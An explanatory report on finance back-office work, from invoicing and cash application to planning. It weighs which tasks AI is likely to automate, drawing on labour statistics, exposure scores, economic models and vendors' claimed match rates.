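# Which back-office finance tasks AI is likely to take over, which stay human, and what the employment data show

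## What does a finance back office do, and who does the work?

A company's finance back office bills customers, records the money that comes in and goes out, keeps the accounts, and prepares budgets and forecasts. A large part of the work follows what accountants call order-to-cash, the steps from a customer's order to payment received and recorded. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit data and software to finance departments, divides these steps into order management, credit, billing, customer payments and cash application (matching each incoming payment to the invoices it settles). Accounts receivable is the money customers owe for goods or services already invoiced, and also the name of the team that manages it. The customer usually has a matching team, accounts payable, which checks invoices and pays them.

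### One invoice, from order to cash

As a typical example, suppose a maker of office chairs sells a furniture retailer 100 chairs at $120 each, with payment due 30 days after the invoice date.

Before the chairs ship, somebody runs a credit check, because the chair maker is in effect lending the retailer $12,000 for those 30 days. Credit authorizers look at a customer's credit record and payment history and use predetermined standards to decide whether to approve new credit, according to *Financial Clerks*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. If the retailer has a $50,000 limit and already owes $41,000, this order would raise its debt to $53,000. Someone then has to hold the order, ask for cash up front, or raise the limit.

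Billing means working out what the customer owes and issuing the invoice. For 100 chairs at one price, the clerk multiplies the price by the quantity, adds freight and tax, and subtracts any discount the salesperson promised. The work is harder when the charge depends on several documents, such as purchase orders, charge slips or hospital records. The invoice then has to reach the right person by email, by post or through the retailer's purchasing portal. If it goes to an unused email address, it won't be paid, and the chair maker may not find out until the payment is overdue on day 31.

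On day 34 a bank transfer of $19,900 arrives, which matches no open invoice. The retailer has paid two invoices at once, this one and another for $8,500, and has withheld $600 because five chairs arrived broken. The remittance advice, a note from the payer listing what the payment covers, would explain this. Billtrust's *The Order-to-Cash Cycle* notes that a paper check may carry the invoice number in its memo line, while the advice for an electronic transfer may come separately, in an email or a phone call. (Billtrust sells cash application software, so it has a reason to emphasize the difficulty.) A clerk finds the email, applies $8,500 to one invoice and $11,400 to the other, and leaves $600 open. Delay hurts the retailer too, because until the clerk posts the payment, its account still shows the full debt and its next order runs into the credit limit.

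The missing $600 is a short payment, and it now becomes a dispute. Someone in receivables asks the warehouse, the carrier and the salesperson whether five chairs really broke in transit. If they did, the chair maker issues a credit note, which cancels that part of the bill. Bookkeepers record every event as two equal entries, so if the chair maker accepts the claim, the life of the invoice looks like this in the accounts:

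| Event | Entries | Still open on the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice goes out | Receivables up $12,000, revenue up $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Clerk applies the payment | Cash up $11,400, receivables down $11,400 | $600 |
| Credit note for five chairs | Revenue down $600, receivables down $600 | $0 |

If the chair maker rejects the claim and the retailer still won't pay, the $600 goes to collections, the work of contacting customers or borrowers whose payments are late to get them to pay. Emagia, another software seller, writes in *Mastering the Order To Cash Process Flow* that collection usually starts with automatic reminders, followed by direct contact from staff if those fail. Emagia also traces many late payments to disputes over the invoice or the goods, so a collector often has to settle a dispute before collecting anything. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bill and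 Account Collectors*, collectors also find debtors, learn why bills are unpaid, negotiate repayment plans, and check that debtors keep to them. If the plan fails, the creditor may go to court. In the survey behind the *Bill and Account Collectors* entry in O*NET OnLine, the Labor Department's database of what each job involves, 78% of respondents said they dealt with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day.

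Customers often pay late, though good figures are hard to find. Mohit Sharma says in the Journal of Accountancy's *How are finance teams really using AI and automation?* (2026) that customers pay around 60% of business-to-business invoices late. Sharma co-founded Pinaka AI, a startup that sells predictions of late payment.

### The work around the chain

Revenue accounting means deciding how much revenue to record from each contract, and in which period. The chairs are an easy case. If the $12,000 had instead bought a year of software, the customer might pay all of it in January, but the seller would typically record $1,000 of revenue a month. The invoice and the bank transfer would look the same in both cases, so the revenue accountant has to read the contract.

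The month-end close is the work of completing, checking and locking the month's accounts. Much of it is reconciliation, which means checking that two records of the same money agree and explaining any difference. The chair maker's staff compare the bank statement with the cash recorded in the books, and the list of unpaid invoices with the receivables total. If the month ends on day 32, the $12,000 is still unpaid, and somebody has to judge whether the company will get all of it. Once the accounts are locked, a correction normally has to go into the following month.

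Financial planning and analysis (FP&A) is budgeting, forecasting, and explaining to managers why results differ from plan. An FP&A analyst at the chair maker would want to know when the retailer's money will arrive, because the company has wages to pay. The analyst would also check this year's chair sales against the budget. If sales are behind, the analyst has to find out why, and the accounts may not show the reason, such as a lost customer or a factory that shut for a week.

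### Who does it, according to the official statistics

The evidence on jobs later in this report relies heavily on US counts of workers by occupation. The table matches each kind of work to its nearest official occupation and shows the education typically needed to enter it and the median annual pay reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay is for May 2025, except for credit and billing clerks, whose figures are for May 2024.

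| Work | Nearest official occupation | Typical entry education | Median pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit check | Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | High school diploma | $49,130 |
| Billing | Billing and posting clerks | High school diploma | $47,170 |
| Collections | Bill and account collectors | High school diploma | $47,030 |
| Cash application, bookkeeping, reconciliation | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Some college | $50,670 |
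| Revenue accounting, month-end close | Accountants and auditors | Bachelor's degree | $83,680 |
| Budgets | Budget analysts | Bachelor's degree | $91,640 |
| Forecasts and analysis | Financial analysts | Bachelor's degree | $103,570 |
| Running the department | Financial managers | Bachelor's degree | $166,570 |

Accountants earn about $33,000 more than bookkeeping clerks. Many of the jobs below that pay gap are tactical (or transactional) roles, which mostly involve processing individual transactions by set procedures. The gap doesn't separate these roles from the others perfectly, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics category *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* includes both people who keep an entire organization's books and accounting clerks at larger companies who handle one narrow task.

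The map fails in several places, some of them important. "Accounts receivable clerk" is not a separate occupation. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists it as one of many job titles for bookkeeping clerks, whose tasks also include issuing invoices. "Accounts receivable specialist" is a title for bill collectors, who also post payments to customers' accounts. In 2012, O*NET OnLine's *Billing, Cost, and Rate Clerks* listed "accounts receivable clerk" under billing clerks as well. So three people working on the chair maker's invoices could be counted in three different official occupations, and no published count isolates the receivables team.

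FP&A has the same problem. O*NET OnLine's *How do they match* lists "Financial Planning and Analysis Analyst" only as an alternate title for financial and investment analysts. The O*NET OnLine profile of that occupation groups "planning analyst" with equity researchers and portfolio managers, and most of the tasks it lists involve investments, such as pricing securities. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts*, 24% of financial and investment analysts work in securities and related businesses, and only 11% work in "management of companies", which covers head offices. Budget analysts seem closer to FP&A because they write reports explaining why spending differed from the approved budget, but the Bureau's *Budget Analysts* places 26% of them in the federal government, 24% in state and local government and 15% in education. A cut in federal hiring would therefore affect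 budget analyst employment more than any change in corporate planning teams.

Many billing clerks work in health care. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, doctors' offices, general hospitals and the offices of other health practitioners employed 125,770 of the 430,220 billing and posting clerks, or 29%. Their work often involves insurers and medical codes, and My Next Move's *Billing & Posting Clerks*, a Labor Department careers page, lists the hospital systems Epic and MEDITECH among the software they use. Collectors are also an awkward fit for the back office, because many work in call centres for outside agencies, collecting debts owed to someone else. Business support services employ 25% of collectors, lenders and related firms 21%, and health care 11%. Much of what they collect is consumer debt, such as credit cards and student loans.

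The senior occupations are broad too. Accountants and auditors include people who examine other companies' books, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 32% of financial managers work in finance and insurance, where managing money is the main business rather than a back-office task. Changes in employment in any of these occupations are therefore only weak evidence about the finance department of an ordinary company.

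### Four generations of software

Software has been taking over parts of this work for decades. The newer kinds mostly run on top of the older ones, so a large company may well use all four at once.

Accounting systems with fixed rules came first. They store orders, invoices and payments, do the arithmetic, and post both entries of a transaction together, which a clerk had to do with paper ledgers. The larger versions are enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which bring together data from across the organization, according to NetSuite, which sells one. A typical rule closes an invoice if a payment quotes its number and the amounts agree. Under that rule, the software processes a plain $12,000 payment by itself, but the $19,900 transfer becomes an exception, an item that the software cannot process by itself and passes to a person. The straight-through rate is the share of items processed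 from start to finish without a person touching them, and sellers of finance software often quote it.

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats fixed clicks and keystrokes across other programs, with no learning. An accounting system applies its rules to data it already holds, whereas an RPA script can log in to the retailer's portal every morning, download the remittance advice and type it into the ledger, even if nobody has connected the two systems. But if the retailer renames a button or moves a column, the script stops, or carries on and enters the wrong figure. This sort of automation can also be slow to set up. Lawrence Amadi of KPMG Africa told the Journal of Accountancy about a seven-month project to automate exporting a telecoms company's subscriber records, checking them and raising exceptions, on a platform that combines RPA with AI. Staff had previously downloaded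 and checked the records by hand about once a week.

Machine-learning models use past records to make predictions or find matches, so nobody has to write a rule for every case. Given a few years of the retailer's payments, a model can score possible explanations for the $19,900 (two invoices less a deduction, for example) and post the best one if its score is high enough. It can also estimate which invoices will go unpaid, which RPA cannot do. Pinaka AI's product uses a company's sales and accounting systems, credit agencies and news to predict who will pay late and why. Sharma, a founder, claims 96% accuracy, but the product is still in pilots at two manufacturers in India, and no published test supports the figure. If 60% of invoices really are late, a program that always answered "late" would be 60% accurate. Sharma also concedes that older automation might have handled the task, but says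 newer AI made the product much faster and cheaper to build.

The matching models need records in a fairly regular form and return a score or a category. A language model can also work with free text it has no specific training on, such as the retailer's email about broken chairs. An AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to finish a task, can then act on the email: look up the delivery record, compare the claim with the carrier's report, draft the credit note and send it to someone for approval. The first of these uses, working with free text, is already common. Janice Stucke, finance chief of CREW Network, a trade association with 35 employees, had ledgers from some 50 entities, each with its own chart of accounts (the list of categories under which an organization records its transactions). She expected spreadsheet macros or RPA to need customizing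 for countless variations in format, so she had ChatGPT map everything to one structure, including the many different labels for "event income". This took her four to five days, compared with an estimated two to three weeks for her staff and a team of consultants. But after handling ten charts perfectly, ChatGPT might switch to a new and unwanted method on the next, and she could not get it to produce formulas that verified its own work. She wrote those formulas herself and checked the new ledger against the old one, as she would have done with work from a person or an RPA script.

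Software sellers now offer both generative AI and agents for receivables. *The Top Trends Shaping The AR Automation Ecosystem In 2026*, from Forrester, a firm that sells research on such products, sorts the sellers into five groups, from receivables specialists to broad platforms that also handle the close. Forrester repeats sellers' reports that customers have cut days sales outstanding, the average time a company waits for its money, by more than half, but warns that companies with fragmented systems will struggle to adopt the software. Results across finance departments have been more modest so far. A Gartner report cited by the Journal of Accountancy found that close to 60% of finance teams were piloting or fully implementing AI projects, and that 7% of finance chiefs saw a strong impact from the investment.

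## Why would routine finance jobs be automated first?

Forecasts of automation in finance departments usually start with the tactical jobs of issuing invoices, posting payments and chasing late ones. Gartner (2025) predicts that AI will take over basic transactional work and that finance teams will change from a pyramid into a diamond, with very few entry-level staff. Bain & Company surveyed 102 senior finance executives in early 2026. Most expected headcount in tax, treasury and investor relations to hold steady over the next 12 months, but about half expected AI to reduce it in transactional work such as invoice-to-cash and the period close, according to CFO Brew's *Some finance subfunctions are safer from AI than others, Bain finds* (2026). Ali Hussain, who runs the software company Tabs, told CFO Dive that it is an open question when companies will stop needing many of the more tactical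 jobs.

Gartner and Bain sell advice on this kind of change, and Tabs sells AI for billing and collections, so their agreement counts for little unless the reasoning holds up. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Tactical work comes in high volume. Connecting and testing the software costs about the same for 500 invoices as for 50,000, so the cost per item is low where there are many items.
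2. It follows rules. Two clerks with the same payment and the same open invoices should post it the same way.
3. It leaves digital records. A company can use years of old payments, and the invoices they settled, to train software or to test it.
4. People can check it cheaply. A payment on the wrong invoice leaves a balance that somebody will probably notice within weeks, whereas a bad revenue forecast looks like a good one until the quarter ends.
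5. Companies automate first where a given saving costs them least.

So tactical roles will lose work to AI before accountants, analysts and managers do.

Pay gives companies a reason to automate analysts' work first. At US median pay, an hour of a financial analyst's time costs about twice as much as an hour of a bookkeeping clerk's, so a company saves more for each analyst hour it automates. For routine jobs to go first, their high volume and easy checking have to outweigh that difference. Hussain gives a slightly different explanation. He says Tabs' customers trust AI agents more to handle billing or collections from end to end than to handle audit, compliance or revenue reconciliation, and he attributes this more to comfort than to technical limits. If he is right, the order of automation depends partly on how serious a mistake would be, and it could change quickly as finance chiefs get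 used to the software.

Automating some of a job's tasks also doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. A clerk who no longer types in invoices may have plenty of other work. Economists have several conflicting models of what happens next.

### What earlier computers did to routine work

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed treating a job as a set of tasks and asking which of them a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do routine tasks, which follow procedures explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Recording transactions and reconciling bank statements fit that description, but persuading an angry customer to accept a repayment plan does not. Their prediction has held up well for employment. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) cites many studies in which jobs heavy in routine tasks shrank across industrialized countries over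 four decades. The prediction has held up less well for pay, which did not consistently fall in those jobs.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built on this approach by separating the effects of automation. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose their share of what the company produces, which economists call displacement. Production also gets cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks can also appear, such as reviewing the matches that software proposes. Overall, pay could rise or fall. New tasks are a large part of the economy over the long run. In 2011–2023, 18% of US workers held jobs that had appeared since 1970, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. In the model, however, new tasks don't necessarily appear in the department that lost the old ones.

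### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson ask why pay held up in some routine jobs and fell in others. They start with two occupations that computers changed greatly. Their estimates below come from US census data, and wages are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Wage, 1980 | Wage, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
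| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their number fell 32%. (The rounded counts in the table give a 31% drop.) Inventory clerks' wages fell 13%, while their employment rose 175%.

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks computers remove. They define expertise as the ability to perform a specific task, and they assume that everybody in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do what remained, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices.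 Almost anyone can do the counting and shelving that remained, so more people could enter the occupation and wages fell.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and scored each task's difficulty by how rare and specialized its words are compared with ordinary English. This is an odd way to measure expertise, but it predicts which occupations pay more. When occupations lost their easier tasks, wages tended to rise and employment tended to fall. The reverse tended to happen when they lost their harder tasks. Separately, employment fell in occupations that lost tasks overall.

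Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that computers may have reduced the number of accounting clerks in another way, by making each clerk so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. They rule this out in their model by assuming that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending rises. That seems a poor description of billing. The chair maker sends an invoice when it sells chairs, and it won't send more because invoices have become cheap. Also, if the lowest-paid clerks leave, average pay rises even when nobody gets a raise. So "fewer and better paid" describes the occupation as a whole, but a clerk who was in it in 1980 may not have gained anything. The number of clerks also fell slowly, by 32% over 38 years, or about 1% a year.

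### How many people does the remaining work need?

If demand for invoices doesn't respond to their cost, the effect of automation on a team is mostly arithmetic:

staff needed = volume of work × hours per item ÷ hours per worker

Suppose a receivables team handles 18,000 invoices a month, each invoice takes 10 minutes of staff time, and each clerk works 150 hours a month. The team needs 3,000 hours of work a month, or 20 clerks. If AI cuts the time per invoice to 5 minutes while growing sales raise the volume by 20%, to 21,600, the team needs only 1,800 hours, or 12 clerks, which is 40% fewer. The volume would have to double to keep all 20 clerks busy.

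The 10 minutes is an average, and a few difficult invoices may account for most of it. Suppose 80% of the invoices take 5 minutes each and the other 20% are exceptions that take 30 minutes, which also averages 10. Software that handles all the easy invoices without help has a straight-through rate of 80%, but it saves only 4 of the 10 minutes. At the original volume, the team falls from 20 clerks to 12, which is half the reduction of an 80% cut. If a clerk also spends one minute checking each invoice that the software processed, that adds 240 hours of work a month, or 1.6 clerks.

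The clerks who stay would spend all day on exceptions, much like Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks. KPMG's *CFO playbook for human AI workforce* describes the same change, with receivables accountants moving from matching invoices to managing exceptions. KPMG, which sells consulting on such projects, presents this as a better job, but by the arithmetic above, only 12 of the 20 clerks would stay to do it.

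A lower need for staff doesn't have to mean layoffs. If a team's volume grows by 20% and the time per item falls by 17%, the team needs about the same number of people. CFO Brew's *AI is coming for finance jobs* (2025) reports that several finance leaders at a 2025 Gartner conference said they weren't laying anyone off because of AI, but didn't plan to grow their teams much either.

The biggest difference between clerks and analysts may also be how much their workload can grow. Sales limit the number of invoices, but nothing comparable limits the number of forecasts. If a forecast takes an hour instead of a week, managers may ask for one every week, or a separate one for each product. Bain already recommends AI to finance chiefs for reforecasting quickly when tariffs or interest rates change. No one knows how much extra analysis managers would use, but on this reasoning AI could save the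 same share of time in both jobs and still eliminate far more clerk jobs than analyst jobs.

### Do exposure scores put clerks first?

Premise 2, that tactical work follows rules, was a stronger argument when software could do little except follow rules. Language models can also read contracts and write commentary on a budget. Gartner itself expects AI to do some of the analysts' work. Its forecast for 2030, *AI Finance Transformation*, describes systems that detect shifts in profit margins and write the explanations, which is a central task of FP&A. If AI can do both kinds of work, there is less reason to expect clerks' jobs to be automated first.

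Researchers try to answer such questions with exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used expert ratings to estimate which occupations computers could take over. Later researchers used patent texts, AI test results and ratings of individual tasks. One reason for caution is that a similar exercise for offshoring classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later, according to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*.

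The best-known scores of tasks' exposure to language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which combined human ratings with GPT-4's. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if it would also need software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. The scores cover the "hours per item" part of the staffing sum, not volume. Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid jobs may be more exposed, which is the opposite of what the argument that tactical roles will be automated first would suggest. Clerks are still highly exposed on this measure. Anthropic calculates an average of 90% for office and administrative occupations.

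Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also published its own exposure measure in March 2026. It counts a task only if language models could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work, and it gives half weight when Claude assists a person instead of doing the task outright. Office support and business and financial jobs are among the four most exposed groups, according to HR Dive. On CBS News's list of the top ten occupations, financial and investment analysts rank seventh, at 57%. Bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks and accountants are not on the list, so they can score no higher than the tenth occupation's 47%.

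The table sets these figures beside two others. The first column comes from *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), which ranks occupations by their exposure to language models. The last column comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), in which Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 finance executives which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. They divided the mentions of replacement by the mentions of enhancement, so a ratio above 1 means the executives mentioned replacement more often. They calculated ratios for broad groups, so each occupation in the table has its group's ratio.

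| Occupation | Language-model exposure, 2023 (rank) | Observed use of Claude, 2026 | Replace-to-enhance ratio of its group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing and posting clerks | 1.136 (147th) | 47% or less | 2.025 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 1.155 (142nd) | 47% or less | 2.025 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | – | 47% or less | 2.025 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.214 (128th) | 47% or less | 0.829 |
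| Budget analysts | 1.300 (93rd) | 47% or less | 0.829 |
| Financial and investment analysts | – | 57% | 0.829 |
| Financial managers | 1.295 (95th) | 47% or less | 0.138 |

On the first two measures, analysts are at least as exposed as clerks. Only the finance executives put clerks clearly first, but they answered a different question, so the results may not conflict. AI might save both groups the same amount of time, and a company might use that to cut its spending on clerks while asking its analysts to do more.

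The executives' ratio has its own problems. The executives are mostly finance chiefs, and the lowest ratio in the table, 0.138, is for the group that includes their own occupation, along with chief executives and marketing managers. The group with bookkeeping clerks also includes customer service staff, a common target for automation. When a company mentioned both replacement and enhancement for the same group, Baslandze and colleagues counted it as replacement. John Graham, one of the researchers, says in a Wall Street Journal article reposted by the Controllers Council (2026) that AI could eventually hit highly educated staff too, "but probably not in 2026".

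The exposure scores aren't much more reliable. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares five of them. The theoretical scores by Eloundou and colleagues have a correlation of 0.85 with an older expert-style measure but only 0.65 with Anthropic's usage data, which means they account for about 42% of the variation in where people use Claude. They also reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and the models have improved enormously since. Asking newer models to redo the ratings may not help. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* found that different AI models produce rankings of at-risk jobs that barely correlate with each other.

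Anthropic compared its measure of observed exposure with the US government's employment projections to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. The scores by Eloundou and colleagues show no such relationship. Both results are based on forecasts, so they don't show whether exposed workers have lost jobs.

### Can one difficult step save a job?

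All these scores average over a job's tasks, and several economists think that is a mistake. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who gets most of a recipe right but spoils the dish with one bad step. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

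Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI with a model that multiplies the quality of each task to get the quality of the whole job. Suppose that handling the retailer's short payment from the chair example takes five steps. Software gets each of the first four right 99% of the time, but it correctly judges whether five chairs really broke only 60% of the time. All five steps are then right 58% of the time. If a person who is right 95% of the time makes the last judgment, the figure rises to 91%. The person has become more valuable, because good work on the first four steps is wasted if the last decision is wrong. In the model, a worker whose other tasks are automated also has more time for the remaining ones and does them better, so pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on each other in this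 way.

A step that is hard to automate protects the analyst better than the clerk, because a budget is one large piece of work in which every step has to be right, while a clerk handles thousands of separate items. The steps within one invoice depend on each other, but a difficult dispute with one customer doesn't stop software from processing the next customer's payment without human help. The company still needs a person for the 20% of invoices that include a hard step, but it can do without most of the hours it used to spend on the other 80%.

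Even the hard step may not stay with a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. In the model, giving AI a step that humans do better can be worthwhile if AI already does the steps on either side. This makes sense, since passing work to a person and back takes time. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones. Order-to-cash is a long sequence of such steps. If software sends the invoice and posts the payment, a company has a reason to let it read the remittance email in between, even if a clerk would read it slightly better.

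The clerk also may not be the one who keeps the hard step. Autor and Thompson assume that an occupation's remaining tasks stay within that occupation, so their accounting clerks end up with the interesting problems. But Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that companies can redraw jobs to keep the senior one and eliminate the less expert one. At the chair maker, an accountant already judges at month-end whether the retailer will pay. If that accountant also took over the disputes about broken chairs, the company would still need human judgment, but it might not need a receivables clerk.

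## How much of billing and payment matching can AI do?

The better evidence suggests that cash application software can match between about half and a little over 90% of payments without a person, depending largely on whether payers quote a usable reference. Sellers of the software advertise match rates of 95% or even 99%. The saving in staff time tends to be smaller than the match rate, because the payments left over take longer to match. Published tests of AI on billing are much scarcer outside health care, so the answer there depends more on what the work involves.

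### From contract to invoice

Billing for 100 chairs at one price is about as easy as billing gets. Suppose instead that a software company sells access to an online service. Its bill for March takes five steps:

1. **Read the contract.** The customer pays $2,000 a month, which includes 100,000 requests to the service, and 2 cents for each extra request. From the second year it gets 10% off the extra requests. Someone has to turn these terms into settings in the billing system.
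2. **Meter the usage.** The service logs 160,000 requests in March, so the customer owes for 60,000 extra.
3. **Compute the charge and the tax.** The extra requests cost $1,200, or $1,080 after the discount, which brings the bill to $3,080. With 8% sales tax it comes to $3,326.40.
4. **Issue the invoice**, in whatever format and through whatever channel the customer accepts.
5. **Correct it.** The customer complains that 10,000 of the requests were repeats caused by an outage. The company agrees and issues a credit note for $180 plus $14.40 in tax.

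Ordinary software counts requests and multiplies them by a price more reliably than a language model does. It can also look up tax rates, but someone has to classify the product first, and US states disagree about whether hosted software is taxable. Language models are more useful for reading contracts and complaints. If a model gets the start date of a discount wrong, every later invoice could be wrong. But one contract may produce dozens of invoices, so having a person check the billing settings once adds little work per invoice.

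*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives an example of this kind of reading from the buyer's side. The system checked a supplier's invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract with 15 line items. It split the job into eight small tasks, gave each task to five AI agents and took a majority vote. It found that the supplier had overcharged by $234.18 by applying the wrong service tier to the maintenance fees. The agents disagreed only once, when one of them added up a column incorrectly, an error a spreadsheet would not make. This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the system would miss an overcharge or report one that didn't exist.

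### Electronic invoicing

A company can save a lot of billing work just by sending invoices electronically. APQC, a benchmarking organization, found that top performers invoice 80% of their line items electronically or automatically, compared with 20% for bottom performers. Billtrust's *2026 Accounts Receivable Benchmark Report* (2026) found that the company's customers sent 82% of their invoices electronically in 2025 and saved up to six minutes per invoice by automating. Billtrust sells the software, and "up to" could mean most customers saved much less.

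An invoice emailed as a PDF is electronic, but the customer still has to get the numbers out of it, which AI has become good at doing. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) compared an extractor built on a language model with an older method that relies on page layout, and the language model was consistently more accurate across different invoice designs.

AI's improvement at reading invoices is largely irrelevant where governments require electronic invoicing. Italy has required most businesses to invoice each other through a government exchange since 2019, and Belgium has required structured electronic invoices between businesses since January 2026. A structured invoice is a data file with a labeled field for each item, such as the tax number, the due date and the total. The buyer's accounting system can load it directly, without anyone typing in the data and without AI to identify the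 total. Italy's exchange can also reject an invoice with a missing field before it reaches the customer. Because these rules remove data entry without AI, a study that attributed every lost billing job in Italy or Belgium to AI would be wrong. The rules don't prevent or correct wrong prices.

### How software matches a payment

Cash application starts with finding and reading the remittance advice. Nacha, which governs the main US network for transfers between bank accounts, estimates that 71% of the remittance information for electronic payments travels separately from the money, according to Citizens Bank, which sells receivables services. Before software can match such a payment, it has to find the advice in an inbox or on a portal and work out which transfer it belongs to.

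The software then looks for an exact match on invoice number and amount, though companies often allow small differences. In Celonis' *AR Cash App example*, a customer pays $1,999 against three invoices that total $2,000. The software closes all three because the missing dollar is within a $5 tolerance.

If there is no exact match, the software can look for an approximate one. Oracle's *AutoMatch Combined Weighted Thresholds* gives an example in which the software compares three details of a payment with an open invoice and weights each by importance:

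| Detail | On the invoice | On the payment | Similarity | Weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer number | 1001 | 1005 | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Invoice number | 10010 | 1001 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Amount after discount | 120.65 | 120.65 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The total is 81%, which is above the example company's threshold of 75%, so the software posts the payment automatically. Below 75%, the software would recommend the match to a clerk, and below a second threshold it would recommend nothing. This is rather alarming, because both the customer number and the invoice number are wrong, and 1005 could easily be another customer. A cautious company would probably want a higher threshold.

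Machine-learning models don't need these hand-chosen weights. SAP, the German maker of accounting software, runs fixed rules first and uses its model only on what the rules leave unmatched. Workday, a competitor, says its model's inputs include the age of the invoice, the memo and the payment reference. For the retailer's $19,900 transfer, a model might assign 88% confidence to the right explanation and 5% to another set of invoices that happens to add up to the same amount.

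SAP's customers then set one confidence level for showing a proposal to a clerk and another for posting it automatically. In SAP's training example, the software may post a proposal only at 100% confidence, and everything else becomes an exception. Lowering the posting level raises both the straight-through rate and the number of wrong matches.

Finance departments seem to disagree about how little human oversight to accept. Watson and Rowand's *AR Operations Today* (2026), a survey of 430 receivables leaders for Activant Capital, found that 90% were comfortable with AI agents handling tasks autonomously or with light oversight. Activant invests in Stuut, which sells such agents, and the survey question did not separate full autonomy from light oversight. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that finance departments have adopted generative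 AI quickly but have been far more cautious about letting it act on its own.

### What match rates have companies achieved?

The most informative test is a few years old. *On the problem of entity matching* (Czekaj, Biegus and colleagues, 2022) used real bank transfers from members, or their parents, paying fees to seven Polish sports clubs. The clubs asked payers to quote a member ID, but only about 65% of transfers included one. The researchers required 99% precision, meaning 99 of every 100 matches the software made had to be right, because staff need much longer to find and fix a wrong match than to add a missing one.

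At that level, a standard machine-learning model found 78% of the correct matches, and the researchers' best version found 92%. Even the standard model found nearly all the matches for transfers with an ID. Without an ID, it found 49% and the best version found 83%. Much of the improvement came from comparing the candidate members with each other. Every member gets a low score for a transfer without an ID, but if one scores clearly higher than the rest, that member is probably the right match.

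These figures somewhat overstate how well a working system would perform, because the researchers removed transfers that the clubs' staff hadn't matched to anyone, such as donations. A working system would have to handle those too.

Newer tests with language models are much smaller. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a team of AI agents matched 8 of 9 supplier invoices to a company's recorded expenses. With only nine invoices, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to over 99%.

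Most other figures come from software vendors. SAP's *Accenture* (2024) describes how the consulting firm more than doubled its automatic processing with SAP's software. SAP chose to publish this customer story, so the modest result is more believable than most. Billtrust reports rates for payments made through its own payment product, which should be easier to match than average bank transfers. Stuut gives a rate across 74 customers, and Serrala's *SAP-embedded cash application automation software* advertises a maximum rate.

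| Source | What it counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czekaj and colleagues | Correct matches found, at 99% precision | 92% |
| SAP, on Accenture | Payments cleared automatically | 54% |
| SAP, on Accenture | The same, plus matches a clerk accepts with one click | 67% |
| Billtrust | Payments matched, 2025 | 88.5% |
| Billtrust | Invoice lines matched, 2025 | 93.8% |
| Stuut | Payments matched automatically, 2025 | 95% or more |
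| Serrala | Cash application work automated | "Up to 99%" |

The rates aren't comparable, as some of the sellers admit. Billtrust's *Evaluating Cash Application Software?* (2026) gives the example of a $10,000 payment that covers five invoices. If the software finds the right customer but matches only four of the invoices, it scores 100% by payment and 80% by invoice line. Billtrust warns that the rate by payment is almost always higher and can make a product look better than it is. Among its own customers, though, the rate by payment is lower, which could happen if payments covering many invoices match unusually well. Sidetrade's *Defining Cash App Success* points out that a payment can count as automated even if it is posted to the wrong invoice, or to the customer's account without settling any particular invoice.

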